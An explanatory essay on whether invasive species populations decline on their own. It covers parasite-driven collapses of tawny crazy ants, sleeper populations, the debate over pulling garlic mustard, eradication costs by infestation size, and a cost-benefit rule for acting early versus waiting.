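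Argentine ants in southern California showed no sign of a general collapse after 12 to 14 years, which is close to the average lifetime of a New Zealand population. They have also spread slowly in northern California and persisted in Bermuda for about 60 years. The Californian populations form supercolonies, as the New Zealand ones do, so the presence of a supercolony is not enough to predict a collapse within a decade or two.

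The cause is much clearer for the tawny crazy ant, a South American species that has spread through Texas and the Gulf states. In *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022) followed 15 local populations for up to nine years. At some point, 13 of them carried a microsporidian, a fungus-like parasite that lives inside cells. All 13 declined, and eight disappeared. Infected populations typically lost 86% of their ants a year and died out four to seven years after the parasite arrived. Uninfected populations varied a good deal from year to year but showed no overall decline.

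The parasite kills populations by shortening workers' lives. Tawny crazy ants nearly stop raising young between September and April, and infected workers do not live long enough to be replaced in spring. Infected populations typically shrank about 60-fold from autumn to spring and then grew only 8.6-fold over the warmer months. Dividing 8.6 by 60 gives a yearly λ of 0.14, which matches the 86% loss.

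To test whether the parasite was the cause, LeBrun and colleagues released infected ants into two other populations. The parasite was almost everywhere within seven months, and the ants had gone from both study areas within about two and a half years. At one site, a few ants caught before the release later turned out to have light infections, so the parasite may already have been spreading there. At the other, the team had tested ants from 106 nests over three years without finding it. Two sites are a small sample, but together with the natural collapses they are strong evidence that the parasite was the cause.

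Simberloff and Gibbons allow an exception for species that collapse repeatedly. The Argentine ant as a whole does not meet it, because its record in California is so different, but its New Zealand populations might if repeated searches confirm that the ants have gone. Tawny crazy ants fit the exception best, since local populations have also vanished in Colombia and on St Croix in the Caribbean. In the Gulf states, however, the forecast depends on whether a population is infected. A positive test there would justify expecting a collapse within several years, but after a negative test the date would be very uncertain. Six of the eight populations that began the study uninfected later acquired the parasite, between 5 and 114 months after sampling started. The parasite then takes four to seven years to cause a collapse, so the wait would range from about four and a half years to more than 16.

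The record of collapses does not cover invasive species in general either. Lori Lach, an ecologist then at the University of Western Australia, told reporters that nobody had seen such a collapse in "thousands of other invasive species", according to Zee News.

None of these researchers recommends leaving ants alone. The New Zealand team warned against abandoning eradication and hoped to enhance the suspected diseases for use in control, and LeBrun and colleagues want similar parasites tested against other supercolonial insects. Around two thirds of attempts to eradicate invasive ants have failed, according to *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, which is a reason to look for something better than poison. Poisoning could in principle even delay a natural collapse, if thinning out the nests slowed the spread of a disease. That would be a reason for testing ants for the parasite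 before treating them, and perhaps for delaying treatment where it is already common. Releasing infected ants is biological control rather than waiting for a natural decline.

### Recognising a bust in time

Most managers have no equivalent of the ant parasite to test for, so they must rely on counts and can confirm a collapse only late. In Aagaard and Lockwood's study, bird populations took just under four years on average to collapse, and the definition of a collapse required numbers to stay low for three more years. A manager who applied the same rule would typically confirm a collapse about seven years after the peak.

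An earlier sign would have to be very reliable to justify waiting. Suppose an invader has a 5% chance of collapsing in the next five years, and a certain sign appears in 80% of populations that are about to collapse and 20% of those that are not. Among 1,000 such populations, 40 of the 50 that will collapse show the sign, but so do 190 of the other 950. Finding it raises the chance of collapse to only about 17%. To make a collapse more likely than not, the sign would have to be more than 19 times as common in populations about to collapse as in the rest. Infection in tawny crazy ants may be that reliable. Low genetic variation probably is not, and the meaning of ulcers in lionfish is still unclear.

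Strayer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of a coming collapse in predation, food supplies and the invader's interactions with native species, or adapting methods researchers use to anticipate other ecological collapses. Researchers would need to test any such sign on populations that did not collapse as well as on those that did, which is why the uninfected ants are so valuable.

### Native resistance over centuries

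Thompson's expectation that invaders gradually lose their advantage depends on native species becoming better at resisting them. In *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, Sheppard, Brian and colleagues (2026) combined 240 experiments on how native communities affect introduced plants. Some compared plants grown with and without native species such as competitors or herbivores, and others compared plots with many or few native species. On average, introduced plants did about three quarters of a standard deviation worse where native resistance was present or stronger. Competition from native plants had the strongest effect. Soil organisms had no consistent effect, which weakens the general argument that Davis drew from soil pathogens, though pathogens could still affect a particular plant such as garlic mustard.

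The team then compared plants by residence time, the number of years each species had been present in the region, which ranged from 6 to 523. Native resistance was weaker against plants with longer residence times, up to about 200 years, and became stronger beyond that. If single invasions follow the same course, a manager who waits for native resistance to strengthen could see it weaken for several generations.

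The evidence for the 200-year turning point is thin. A curve fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line (P = 0.048), and the curved term narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The average residence time was 146 years, well short of 200. The experiments compared different species with different residence times, so plants introduced in the 1700s may differ from recent arrivals for reasons other than time. The results mostly concern how well plants grew or survived, because only eight of the 240 studies measured population growth. A plant can grow less well among native competitors while its population still increases (λ above 1).

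Sheppard and colleagues also built a mathematical model of an invader and the native enemies that eat it. The best-performing types on both sides become more common over time. The invader multiplies almost to the limit of its habitat, then falls as more effective enemies spread, and settles at a lower level. In a simplified version with one type of invader and one type of enemy, that level is m/(c × a), where m is the enemy's death rate, c is how efficiently it turns food into offspring and a is its rate of attack. Doubling the attack rate halves the number of invaders, but no increase brings it to zero, because the enemies starve as their food runs out. The model's time units are arbitrary, so it cannot be used to predict whether the fall takes 20 years or 200.

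### Quiet populations that erupt

Low numbers don't prove that the danger has passed, whether the population has crashed or has never boomed. In September 2009, students on a field trip to Lake Mendota in Wisconsin pulled up a net full of spiny water fleas, an introduced predatory crustacean. The lake held billions of them, yet nobody had recorded the species there before. Spear, Walsh and colleagues (2021) report in *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* that sediment cores contained the fleas' spines in layers more than a decade old. A small population had lived in the lake all that time, until an unusually cold summer set off an outbreak.

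Scientists had sampled the lake's plankton regularly, and the fleas may have escaped as many as 200 rounds of sampling. If each round independently had a 1% chance of catching one, there would still be a 13% chance of finding none in 200. Spear and colleagues call such groups sleeper populations, meaning established ones that stay scarce and do little harm until a change in the environment triggers an outbreak. Testing water for traces of DNA can make them easier to find. In a waterway near Chicago, surveyors needed less than one person-day to detect introduced Asian carp from DNA, but 93 person-days to find one by electrofishing.

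A species that has been harmless in one place for years can also do serious damage in another. The brown alga *Rugulopteryx okamurae* arrived in Thau Lagoon, on France's Mediterranean coast, in 2002, and for 13 years it caused no visible harm there and did not spread (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026, *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*). After a secondary introduction at the Strait of Gibraltar in 2015, it spread rapidly, covered reefs and did massive ecological and economic damage.

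The alga erupted at the Strait of Gibraltar, not in Thau Lagoon. In 2014, someone with 12 years of evidence from the lagoon could have been right to judge the alga harmless there, but wrong to apply that judgement to the whole species. Whether removing the French population would have protected Gibraltar depends on where the later arrivals came from. Haubrock and colleagues think precaution can still justify removing a contained population with little visible impact, since it may spread or become harmful when conditions change.

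## When control prolongs an invasion: garlic mustard

Garlic mustard (*Alliaria petiolata*) is a Eurasian woodland plant that botanists first recorded in North America in 1868, on Long Island. It has since spread through forests across much of the continent. Volunteers gather each spring to pull it up, sometimes in "garlic mustard challenges". Bernd Blossey, a plant ecologist at Cornell University, advises people to stop pulling it from established patches. He argues that old patches decline on their own, and that pulling is futile and delays the decline. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

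### A two-year life and a long-lived seed bank

A garlic mustard seed germinates in spring and grows into a rosette, a low cluster of leaves that stays green over winter. In its second year the plant flowers, sheds its seeds in early summer and dies. An average plant sheds 360 seeds and a large one more than 8,000, according to the University of Illinois Extension guide *Garlic Mustard (Alliaria petiolata)* (2022).

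Seeds that do not germinate in their first spring form a seed bank, a store of live seed in the soil. *Where Is Garlic Mustard?*, a 2022 review in *BioScience* by Rodgers, Scanga and colleagues, cites one study in which up to 88% of seeds survived two years in the soil and another in which some remained viable for 13 years or more. Someone who pulls every plant before it flowers will therefore still find seedlings for many springs afterward.

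Jeffrey Corbin of Union College and his team estimated that eradicating garlic mustard at a site in north-eastern New York would require people to pull nearly every plant each year for a decade, and that pulling only 90% could stretch the job to 50 years (Main 2021, *Invasive garlic mustard hurts native species*). Pulling 90% achieves so little because the remaining plants shed so many seeds. If 1,000 plants are about to flower and volunteers pull 900, the other 100 still shed about 36,000 seeds, and fewer than 3% of those have to reach flowering age to replace all 1,000 plants.

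The two-year cycle also makes counts easy to misread. Second-year plants compete with the young rosettes around them, so many patches alternate between years of mostly flowering plants and years of mostly rosettes. A manager who counts only flowering plants may mistake the normal drop after a year of heavy flowering for a population crash.

### What Blossey's team measured

Blossey, Nuzzo and colleagues (2020), in *Residence time determines invasiveness and performance of garlic mustard (Alliaria petiolata)*, followed the plant in permanent plots. Their data page, *Data on long-term demographic information for Alliaria petiolata in eastern North America*, describes counts of seedlings and mature plants in marked half-square-metre squares at sites from New Jersey to Illinois. The longest-running sites have more than ten years of counts. According to Million Trees' *Science meets the "restoration"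 industry*, a post on an advocacy blog, there were 16 plots, and nobody had tried to control the plant in them.

The team used the counts to project λ for each site. For such a projection, researchers estimate what share of plants passes from each life stage to the next and how many seeds each adult produces, then calculate how fast the population would grow if those rates stayed the same. Suppose each flowering plant sheds 300 seeds, 30 of them germinate the next spring, and 2% of the seedlings survive to flower. Each plant then has 0.6 successors two years later, which gives a yearly λ of 0.77 (the square root of 0.6). If another 30 of the seeds germinate one spring later and do equally well, λ rises to about 1.08. A projection that left out the seed bank would wrongly show this population shrinking.

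Projected population growth rates (λ) initially indicated expansion. They fell significantly over the years and ended below 1, which indicates decline, at most sites (at least nine, if there was one plot at each of 16 sites). The local pattern depended on residence time, meaning the age of the patch rather than the time since the species reached the region.

A λ below 1 is a forecast of decline, but the plants had also become scarcer and smaller. Central PA Forest's *Garlic Mustard Management Update* (2018) reprints Blossey's description of large declines in rosette and adult density, stem height and the number of seed pods, based on pooled records from New York and Illinois.

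The choice of sites may have exaggerated the fall. Researchers had set up the plots to prepare for releasing biological control insects, so they probably picked thriving patches, and patches chosen at a high point tend to drop back. But that would not easily explain a decline that depends on the age of the patch, and other researchers have found declines too. In *Invasive Garlic Mustard in a Deciduous New England Forest*, Newell (2021) analysed 22 years of counts from three forest stands in Williamstown, Massachusetts. Newell had predicted that densities would rise, but they drifted down from 1998 to 2015, as the populations alternated between rosettes and adults, and then fell at all three sites after 2016.

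Old patches can decline while the invasion as a whole keeps growing. According to *Garlic mustard*, a page by KISMA, an invasive species group on Michigan's Keweenaw Peninsula, Blossey compares the invasion to a rock thrown into a pond, with ripples moving outwards as the centre returns to normal. Suppose a patch spreads outwards by one metre a year and each spot stays infested for ten years. After ten years the plant covers a disc of about 314 square metres. After 30 years it covers a ring of about 1,570 square metres, five times as much, although the ground inside the ring has recovered. In his 2018 statement, Blossey also warned that garlic mustard will continue to spread to places it has not yet reached.

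### Negative soil feedback

Blossey thinks the old patches decline because of negative soil feedback, in which a plant changes the soil in ways that harm later plants of its own species. Garlic mustard roots release sulphur compounds called glucosinolates, and Blossey told Main that soil microbes are probably feeding on them. As the microbes multiply, they weaken the garlic mustard, which then produces fewer seeds. Eventually too few seedlings reach flowering age to replace the adults, and λ drops below 1, so the plant thins out but is unlikely to disappear.

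The main evidence for this explanation comes from growing plants in soil from an old patch and in the same soil after sterilising it to kill the microbes. If the plants do better in the sterilised soil, something living in the soil was probably holding them back. In the 2018 statement, Blossey wrote that such work made negative soil feedback the most likely cause of the decline, and that other plant species appeared unaffected. In the 2020 paper, Blossey and colleagues more cautiously called this feedback "a potential mechanism". Sterilising soil can also release nutrients, which may themselves improve growth, and the comparison does not identify the microbe responsible.

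Evolution may also contribute to the decline. The conference abstract *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks in the invasive plant Alliaria petiolata* presents evidence that natural selection reduces the plant's production of sinigrin as populations age. Sinigrin is a glucosinolate that harms the soil fungi most native plants rely on to obtain nutrients. Garlic mustard does not need these fungi, so poisoning them gives it an advantage, which should shrink as the plant makes less sinigrin. The two explanations are compatible, but only the first gives a clear reason to think that pulling interferes with the decline.

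Either process would also be far faster than the general strengthening of native resistance, which appeared only after about 200 years in the study by Sheppard and colleagues. Most invaders therefore probably do not follow garlic mustard's course.

### How pulling could make things worse

If garlic mustard roots feed the microbes that suppress it, removing the plants also removes the microbes' food. The microbes then build up more slowly, and the remaining seeds germinate in soil that is still favourable. This is why Blossey says that removal sets back the decline.

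He also gives reasons that do not depend on microbes. Volunteers who pull up plants disturb the soil, which helps buried seeds germinate. They may also carry seeds to new ground and trample native plants. Hetzler (2021), an arborist who reported on a talk by Blossey, adds that hauling away large amounts of plant material strips nutrients from the forest.

Thinning a crowded patch can also backfire. If 1,000 young plants are so crowded that only 10% survive to flower, there will be 100 adults. If a volunteer removes 600 of the young plants and 30% of the other 400 then survive, there will be 120. Newell cites earlier research suggesting that removing immature garlic mustard can be counterproductive for this reason, but found that crowding in the Williamstown stands probably affected only seeds and seedlings. Pulling older rosettes there would be less likely to cause a rebound.

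Unless other trials support it, the claim that pulling garlic mustard prolongs an invasion is only an inference from the proposed mechanism. Million Trees says that nobody had tried to control the plant in the monitored plots. If so, records from those plots can show how unmanaged patches change, but not what pulling would have done. Blossey and colleagues' abstract mentions no comparison of pulled and unpulled plots.

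Hetzler reports such trials. In side-by-side plots, he writes, managed garlic mustard was considerably larger and covered more ground, at times ten times as much. Over ten years, the total weight of plants stayed roughly stable in the managed plots and fell every year in the unmanaged ones. These results would directly support Blossey's claim, but Hetzler does not say how many plots there were or how researchers decided which to manage. If people pulled where the plant was thickest, the managed plots would have had more of it for that reason alone.

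### A randomised trial

Anderson, Bauer and Anderson (2012), in *Garlic mustard's (Alliaria petiolata) effectiveness as an invader*, marked out 240 plots in 2004, each 2.5 metres square, in a forest with garlic mustard. Every year from 2005, they removed the second-year plants from some randomly assigned plots in mid-March and from others in early May, and left the rest alone. In a small square at the centre of each plot, they estimated each plant species' cover, the percentage of the ground beneath its leaves.

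| Measure | No removal | Removal in March | Removal in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover of first-year garlic mustard, 2005 | 33.5% | 35.8% | 28.7% |
| Cover of first-year garlic mustard, 2011 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Sampled squares with no garlic mustard, 2011 | 9% | 67% | 48% |
| Total cover of native plants, 2011 | 55.1% | 66.8% | 65.3% |

The first column supports Blossey's claim that garlic mustard can decline on its own. Where nobody removed it, the cover of first-year plants fell by 97% in six years, which meets the 90% threshold Simberloff and Gibbons used to define a crash.

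The other columns are evidence against the claim that pulling garlic mustard delays its decline. Blossey wrote in 2018 that it declines rapidly "only in places where garlic mustard is not controlled", but in this trial it collapsed in every treatment and fell furthest where the researchers removed it. Native plants covered 10 to 12 percentage points more ground in the plots with removal. Native cover did not differ between treatments in 2004, so removing the garlic mustard probably caused the difference. Anderson and colleagues conclude that garlic mustard's effects persist even when it has become scarce.

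Supporters of leaving the plant alone can point to limits in the trial. The plots were small, so microbes from untreated ground may have reached the treated plots, which would be less likely if volunteers cleared a whole wood. The researchers removed only second-year plants and may have disturbed the soil less than volunteers would. The patch was also already established, so microbes may have built up before the trial began. These are good reasons to repeat the trial on a larger scale with ordinary volunteers. For now, the best available comparison suggests that careful removal speeds up the decline and helps native plants somewhat.

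That benefit may not be worth seven years of work. A manager who had done nothing would still have seen garlic mustard almost vanish from the ground cover by 2011, and could have spent the time on something else.

### Forest floor and forest edge

How much garlic mustard declines depends on the habitat. *Trait variation and long-term population dynamics of the invasive Alliaria petiolata* (Hancock and Stinson, 2023) compared populations at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts, where the plant has grown since at least 1979. The populations were in the shaded forest interior, at edges near roads, trails and houses, and in the zone between, all within about 275 metres of one another. Hancock and Stinson counted each life stage in 2003–2005 and again in 2015–2016, and projected the population growth rate (λ) from the changes.

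In the earlier period, λ was above 1 in all three habitats. A decade later, it was below 1 only in the forest interior. It had also fallen at the edge, but populations there were still projected to grow, and those in the intermediate zone were growing slightly. Flowering plants had become scarcer everywhere, and each produced fewer and lighter seeds. This fits Blossey's account that the plant weakens over time, but also shows that weakened plants can keep multiplying where conditions suit them.

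Seeds from the forest edge could sustain the population in the interior. Ecologists call a population that depends on arrivals from elsewhere a sink, and the population that supplies it a source. Suppose the interior has 100 plants and a λ of 0.8. Without new arrivals, the population would lose 20 plants in the first year and keep shrinking. As long as 20 new plants arrive from the edge each year, it stays at 100.

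Hancock and Stinson infer this supply from the greater density and seed production of the edge plants, and from how λ fell in both habitats. They did not track seeds. About 95% of garlic mustard seeds land within 1.14 metres of the parent, so deer, people or floodwater would have to carry some further to supply the interior regularly. The later λ values also come from a single pair of years, and 2016 was dry, which may have temporarily lowered λ at the sunny edge.

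They suggest that managers could reduce garlic mustard in the interior by eradicating it at the edge. This would be hard because edge patches are the densest and produce the most seed. But their results are a reason not to apply one rule to a whole property. A manager might leave the interior alone and concentrate on places where people and animals are likely to pick up seed, such as trails.

Other forests may behave differently, and the research is too patchy to show how. Rodgers and colleagues found 125 studies with a field component published from 2008 to 2021. Of the 123 whose scale they could determine, 56 (46%) took place at a single site. They warn that researchers may favour densely infested places. They also found a lack of studies that cover many sites or follow the same sites over time, so Blossey and colleagues' monitoring, which does both, is valuable.

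### Deer, earthworms and the harm that remains

Blossey bases his advice as much on what causes the damage as on garlic mustard's decline. He attributes most of the loss of native plants to white-tailed deer, which eat native plants and avoid garlic mustard, and to introduced earthworms, which consume the leaf litter. According to KISMA, native plants recovered at sites where deer numbers had fallen, even while garlic mustard increased. If Blossey is right, pulling garlic mustard removes a symptom of the damage but not its main causes.

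Rodgers and colleagues support much of the case against deer. They cite one study in which garlic mustard needed deer to succeed at some sites, and several in which keeping deer out reduced the plant. They also conclude that garlic mustard is not a strong direct competitor of native plants. The evidence on earthworms is less clear, partly because one common species eats garlic mustard seeds.

Some of the harm has little to do with deer. West Virginia white butterflies lay eggs on garlic mustard in preference to native mustards, and Don Cipollini of Wright State University told Main that all of those eggs die. A small butterfly population could die out before a decline ten years from now could help it. The loss of soil fungi can also last for years after the plants are gone.

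### The advice to landowners

In 2018 Blossey recommended that people stop all active removal of garlic mustard, except where removing a few plants away from well-established populations can stop a new invasion. KISMA quotes him as limiting the exception to the first few plants in an area far from the next infestation, because "if you have a seed bank, you don't stand a chance." A column in the local newspaper North Country Now gives this as a rule of thumb, to pull the plants if they arrived in the past year or two and are still few.

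In the remaining places, he recommends planting native species and protecting them with fences or cages until there are fewer deer. Cornell has stopped actively managing garlic mustard in many of its natural areas, according to a handout from FHIA (2021), a neighbourhood group in Ithaca, New York. KISMA has announced that it will pull less garlic mustard and set up small test sites to see whether the plant declines on the Keweenaw Peninsula as it did in Blossey's plots.

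University of Illinois Extension still recommends control. It advises managers to stop at least 90% of plants from seeding every year for at least five years, then watch for new plants. It warns that sporadic work can make an infestation worse. It accepts some evidence of decline in unmanaged populations at least 50 years old but, citing a 2021 guide for Midwestern managers, calls the findings "not well supported".

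The University of Connecticut's extension service takes a position between the two. In *Garlic mustard (Alliaria petiolata)*, Wallace, Siegel-Miles and Sowizral advise people to look for new invasions and pull them while there are few plants. They estimate that extensive seed banks take at least five to ten years of consistent work, but they also report the Cornell finding that mechanical control of infested areas is counterproductive. They do not say whether a landowner with a large patch should try to control it.

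All three agree about new, small patches but disagree about large ones, partly because their aims differ. The 90% target in Illinois is meant to prevent spread, whereas Corbin's 50-year estimate is how long eradication would take at the same rate of removal. A manager could reasonably pull 90% of the plants beside a trail for years to protect the next valley, without expecting to eradicate them.

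They also give very different estimates of how long a decline takes. In a 2018 statement, Blossey put it at five to ten years after the initial invasion in many cases, but noted the need for more observations. Hetzler gives ten to 12 years, and a columnist in The Lakeville Journal reports ten to 20. University of Illinois Extension's figure of 50 years may refer to how long the plant has been in an area rather than in one patch. At Williamstown, the steep fall came 18 years after counting began. A landowner who expects results in five years could easily conclude too soon that waiting has failed.

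### When leaving a patch alone is defensible

The case for restraint is strongest for a large, old patch in the forest interior. Eradicating it would mean removing nearly every plant for at least a decade, and records from several forests suggest that such patches decline anyway. The case is weaker at a sunny edge or beside a trail, where the plants may still be multiplying and seed can travel, and weaker still where vulnerable butterflies breed. It fails for a new patch of a few plants, which has no seed bank yet and which one person can remove in an afternoon, before it spreads the invasion further.

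A manager who leaves an old patch alone can still check whether it is declining. They could mark squares in the interior and at the edge, and count rosettes and flowering plants separately in each for at least four years. This would cover two full life cycles and reduce the risk of mistaking the alternation between the two stages for a trend. Pulling garlic mustard from a random half of the squares would also test whether removal speeds or slows the decline there.

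The argument for waiting can apply to another invader even if soil microbes play no part in its decline. The manager would need a record of unmanaged populations declining in similar habitat, and reason to think that the harm before the decline is tolerable and that the population will not start new ones in the meantime. Tawny crazy ants that carry the parasite meet the first requirement, since every infected population in the Texas study declined. Zebra mussels also decline predictably when quaggas invade, but the harm continues because the quaggas replace them.

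Anyone who claims that control prolongs an invasion needs further evidence, from treated and untreated populations that were alike at the start.

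## What delay costs and when early action pays

Garlic mustard is much easier to remove from a new patch than from an old one, and the same is true of other invaders. As a population spreads, control costs more and is less likely to succeed. Managers have to weigh the cost and the chance of success against the harm that control would prevent, which is smaller if the population would have declined anyway.

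### Eradication by size of infestation

The California Department of Food and Agriculture tries to remove certain weeds wherever they turn up in the state. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed its records of 53 infestations of 18 plant species between 1972 and 2000. They grouped the infestations by initial gross area, which is the whole area over which the weed was scattered and that crews had to search on every return visit. An infestation counted as eradicated once crews had found no plants there for three years in a row.

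| Initial gross area (hectares) | Infestations | Eradicated by 2000 | Hours worked per eradication | Approximate cost per eradication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 15 | 13 (87%) | 90 | $9,000 |
| 0.1–1 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 550 | $53,000 |
| 1.1–100 | 14 | 5 (36%) | 4,300 | $420,000 |
| 101–1,000 | 13 | 3 (23%) | 59,000 | $5.7 million |
| Over 1,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |

The hours in the table include work on infestations that crews had not yet eradicated, since managers cannot know in advance which efforts will succeed. The costs assume $96 an hour, Rejmánek and Pitcairn's rough figure for wages, travel, herbicide and equipment. By this measure, an eradication in the 101–1,000 hectare group cost more than 600 times as much as one in the smallest group. Crews spent a further 171,000 hours, or about $16 million, on the four largest infestations without eradicating any of them.

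Some of the unfinished efforts may have succeeded after 2000. Gross area can also be misleading. In all three successes above 100 hectares, the weed was so thinly scattered that crews treated less than one hectare. Rejmánek and Pitcairn found that effort rose with area even within a single species, though large infestations might also have involved hardier species.

They also describe two campaigns that made progress on a much larger scale. Australian crews spent eight years and 15,536 hours on a 3,277-hectare infestation of the weed *Bassia scoparia*, and removed it from 98% of the properties where it was known to grow. In North and South Carolina, a 45-year campaign reduced the area infested by the parasitic weed *Striga asiatica* from 20,000 square kilometres to 28, at a cost of more than $250 million. Reducing a large infestation is therefore sometimes possible, but spending that much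 is justified only if the weed threatens a great deal of damage.

Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, found a similar pattern in 173 campaigns against 94 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases worldwide. About half the campaigns succeeded. The success rate was 66.7% where the infested area was below 4,905 hectares and 32.5% where it was larger. In the larger areas, 46.6% of campaigns that began within 11 months of detection succeeded, compared with 15.2% of those that began later. Across all campaigns, success was likely if work began within about four years of the species' arrival or detection.

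These figures may exaggerate the effect of area. Pluess and colleagues recorded the largest area an infestation reached during a campaign, so a campaign could have ended up in the "large" group because it failed. Rejmánek and Pitcairn avoided this problem by using the area at the start of each campaign. Pluess and colleagues also had no area for 73 campaigns, and they counted campaigns still running at the end of 2009 as failures.

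Whether eradication is feasible depends on more than area. EPPO's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), a summary by a European plant protection body, describes a scoring system devised by Panetta and Timmins. The system multiplies the gross area by the sum of four scores, which cover access and the number of separate sites, how hard the weed is to detect, its biology (including how long its seeds live), and how hard it is to kill. Before using the scores, managers check that they can keep the weed from returning and that they have enough money to finish the job. In this formula, effort rises in proportion to area. In California, the hours spent per hectare fell steeply as area increased, so the formula may overstate the effort needed for large infestations.

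A weed infestation can quickly outgrow the smallest size class. One that covers 0.05 hectares and grows by 50% a year will pass 0.1 hectares in less than two years, one hectare in just over seven and 1,000 hectares in about 24. In California, crews had eradicated 87% of infestations smaller than 0.1 hectares but only 43% of those in the next size class. These figures compare different infestations rather than the same ones over time, and each class contains few infestations. Still, they suggest that even a two-year delay can matter.

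### When the harm arrives

Many invaders do little damage at first, which makes delay tempting. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* (2026) projects the cost of five introduced mammals in Japan, including raccoons and mongooses. Costs began to surge 40 to 80 years after a species was first recorded, and 90% of the expected long-term damage typically followed within the next 10 to 20 years.

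The projections assume that numbers rise and then level off, with no bust. A population that starts at a thousandth of what the habitat can support and initially grows by about 16% a year would reach 2% of that limit after 20 years, 29% after 40 and 89% after 60. For the mongoose, the masked palm civet and Pallas' squirrel, the estimated damage stayed minimal until the animals passed a certain density, and then rose steeply. Someone who judged such an invader by its first 20 years could easily conclude it was harmless.

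The projected totals to 2050 range from $0.43 million for the mongoose to $88 million for the civet, so not every invader justifies the same effort. These are upper estimates because they are based on past management trends continuing, and rising damage often prompts people to do more.

When an invader does decline, it matters how long its impact takes to peak. In *Invasion impacts and dynamics of a European-wide introduced species*, Haubrock, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) used counts from 306 European sites to estimate that the New Zealand mud snail's impact peaked about two decades after first detection. The snail can reduce native species and alter nutrient cycling in rivers.

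They used the running total of snails counted over the years as a stand-in for accumulated harm, which they did not measure directly. If the snails boom and then bust, this total follows an S-shaped curve, climbing fastest when they are most abundant and levelling off as they become scarce. For Europe as a whole, the fitted curve was steepest 22.7 years after the first count, in 1979. By then, half the eventual total had accumulated, and the curve reached 99% of that total after 44 years. On this model, if a manager waits for the peak before deciding what to do, half the harm will already have occurred, even if a bust follows.

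The evidence that the snail populations bust is weaker. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the running total of snails at each of the 243 sites with at least six yearly counts, and 143 sites (59%) met their criteria. But a running total can look S-shaped even if the population never changes. If a site has 100 snails in each of ten yearly counts, the total rises in a straight line from 100 to 1,000. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,100 fits that line almost perfectly (R² = 0.99; the researchers required only 0.7) and places a population peak halfway through the record. Haubrock, Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether another curve fitted better.

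The date of the peak is also uncertain. The snail reached Britain in 1859, but "first detection" here means its first appearance in the monitoring data, 120 years later. At individual sites, the peak came on average only about four years after sampling began, with wide variation. The predicted fall to almost nothing about 60 years after the first count lies well beyond the data, which end in 2020. Snail numbers across the sites were still rising on average. Two decades is therefore a rough estimate for one species across a continent, and it is not a reliable guide for managing a single stream.

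Some damage also outlasts the decline. A 2014 conference abstract, *Temporal distribution of damages are critical determinants of the economic valuation*, distinguishes invaders that cause damage only briefly after establishing from those that cause it indefinitely. It notes that discounting, which gives future losses less weight than present ones, reduces the value of keeping out an invader whose damage comes late.

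At a discount rate of 4% a year, damage of $100,000 a year that starts now and never ends is equivalent to a single loss of $2.5 million today. If the damage stops after ten years, the equivalent loss is about $810,000. If it never ends but starts only in 40 years, the loss is about $520,000. By this measure, permanent damage that is slow to arrive can matter less than temporary damage that starts at once. Whether to discount the extinction of a species in the same way as a lost harvest is an ethical question. A low discount rate strengthens the case for acting early against invaders that are slow to cause damage.

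Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, estimate that delayed management has added about $1.2 trillion to the global cost of invasions, compared with immediate management. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much damage immediate management would have prevented, which nobody can observe. It suggests that earlier action against the worst invaders would have saved a great deal of money. But because harmless species add nothing to the total, it does not show that acting against every newcomer would be worth the expense.

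### A rule for deciding

To compare acting with waiting, a manager needs five quantities:

- s, the chance that control works
- C, the cost of control
- D, the damage the invader does before any decline
- p, the chance that it declines on its own
- K, the later loss if it does not decline

If the manager does nothing, the expected loss is D + (1 − p) × K. If the manager acts, they pay C and still suffer that loss whenever control fails, so the expected cost is C + (1 − s) × [D + (1 − p) × K]. Acting is cheaper on average when

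s × [D + (1 − p) × K] > C.

The left side is the loss that control is expected to prevent. Suppose D is $0.5 million and K is $50 million. An early effort has a 90% chance of success and costs $1 million, while a late one has a 10% chance and costs $20 million. The table shows the average gain from acting, with losses as negative numbers.

| Chance of decline (p) | Early effort | Late effort |
|---|---|---|
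| 0% | $44.5 million | −$15.0 million |
| 24% | $33.7 million | −$16.2 million |
| 90% | $4.0 million | −$19.5 million |
| 99% | −$0.1 million | −$19.9 million |

Early control is worth the money unless the probability that the population will decline on its own is above about 98.8%. The 24% rate of collapse among introduced birds is far below that. A manager who is 90% sure of a decline should still act, because a 10% chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $5 million, far more than the cost of control.

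Even if a decline is impossible (p = 0), the late effort is not worthwhile, because it would cost $20 million and prevent an average loss of about $5 million. A manager may therefore be right to leave a widespread invader alone even without expecting it to decline. At p = 0, the late effort would break even only if its chance of success were about 40% rather than 10%, or if the later loss were about $200 million rather than $50 million. In practice the comparison is even less favourable, because some of the damage will have happened before a late effort begins.

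Dividing both sides of the rule by s shows that acting pays when the expected loss from waiting is greater than C/s, the average cost of each success. The last column of the California table is a rough estimate of C/s. For a weed that would eventually cause $1 million of damage, eradication pays at $9,000 per success unless there is a more than 99% chance of a decline that would prevent nearly all the damage. At $5.7 million per success, it does not pay whatever the chance of decline.

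If D alone is greater than C/s, control pays no matter how likely a decline is. In the early example, C/s is about $1.1 million, so if the invader would do $5 million of damage before any decline, control would pay even if the decline were certain. This is why lasting damage is so important. If a native species will die out before the invader's numbers fall, its loss belongs in D, however likely the decline is.

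The example assumes that the manager knows the invader is a serious threat, but managers often don't know this about a new arrival. Suppose only one newcomer in 20 would cause the losses in the example and the rest would do no harm. The average D is then $25,000 and the average K is $2.5 million. If the manager cannot tell which newcomers are dangerous, the early effort pays only if p is below about 57%. If only one in 100 were dangerous, an early effort costing $1 million per newcomer would not pay at any p, though removing a patch for a few thousand dollars still could. Davis's demand for evidence of harm is therefore strongest where control is expensive and most newcomers are harmless.

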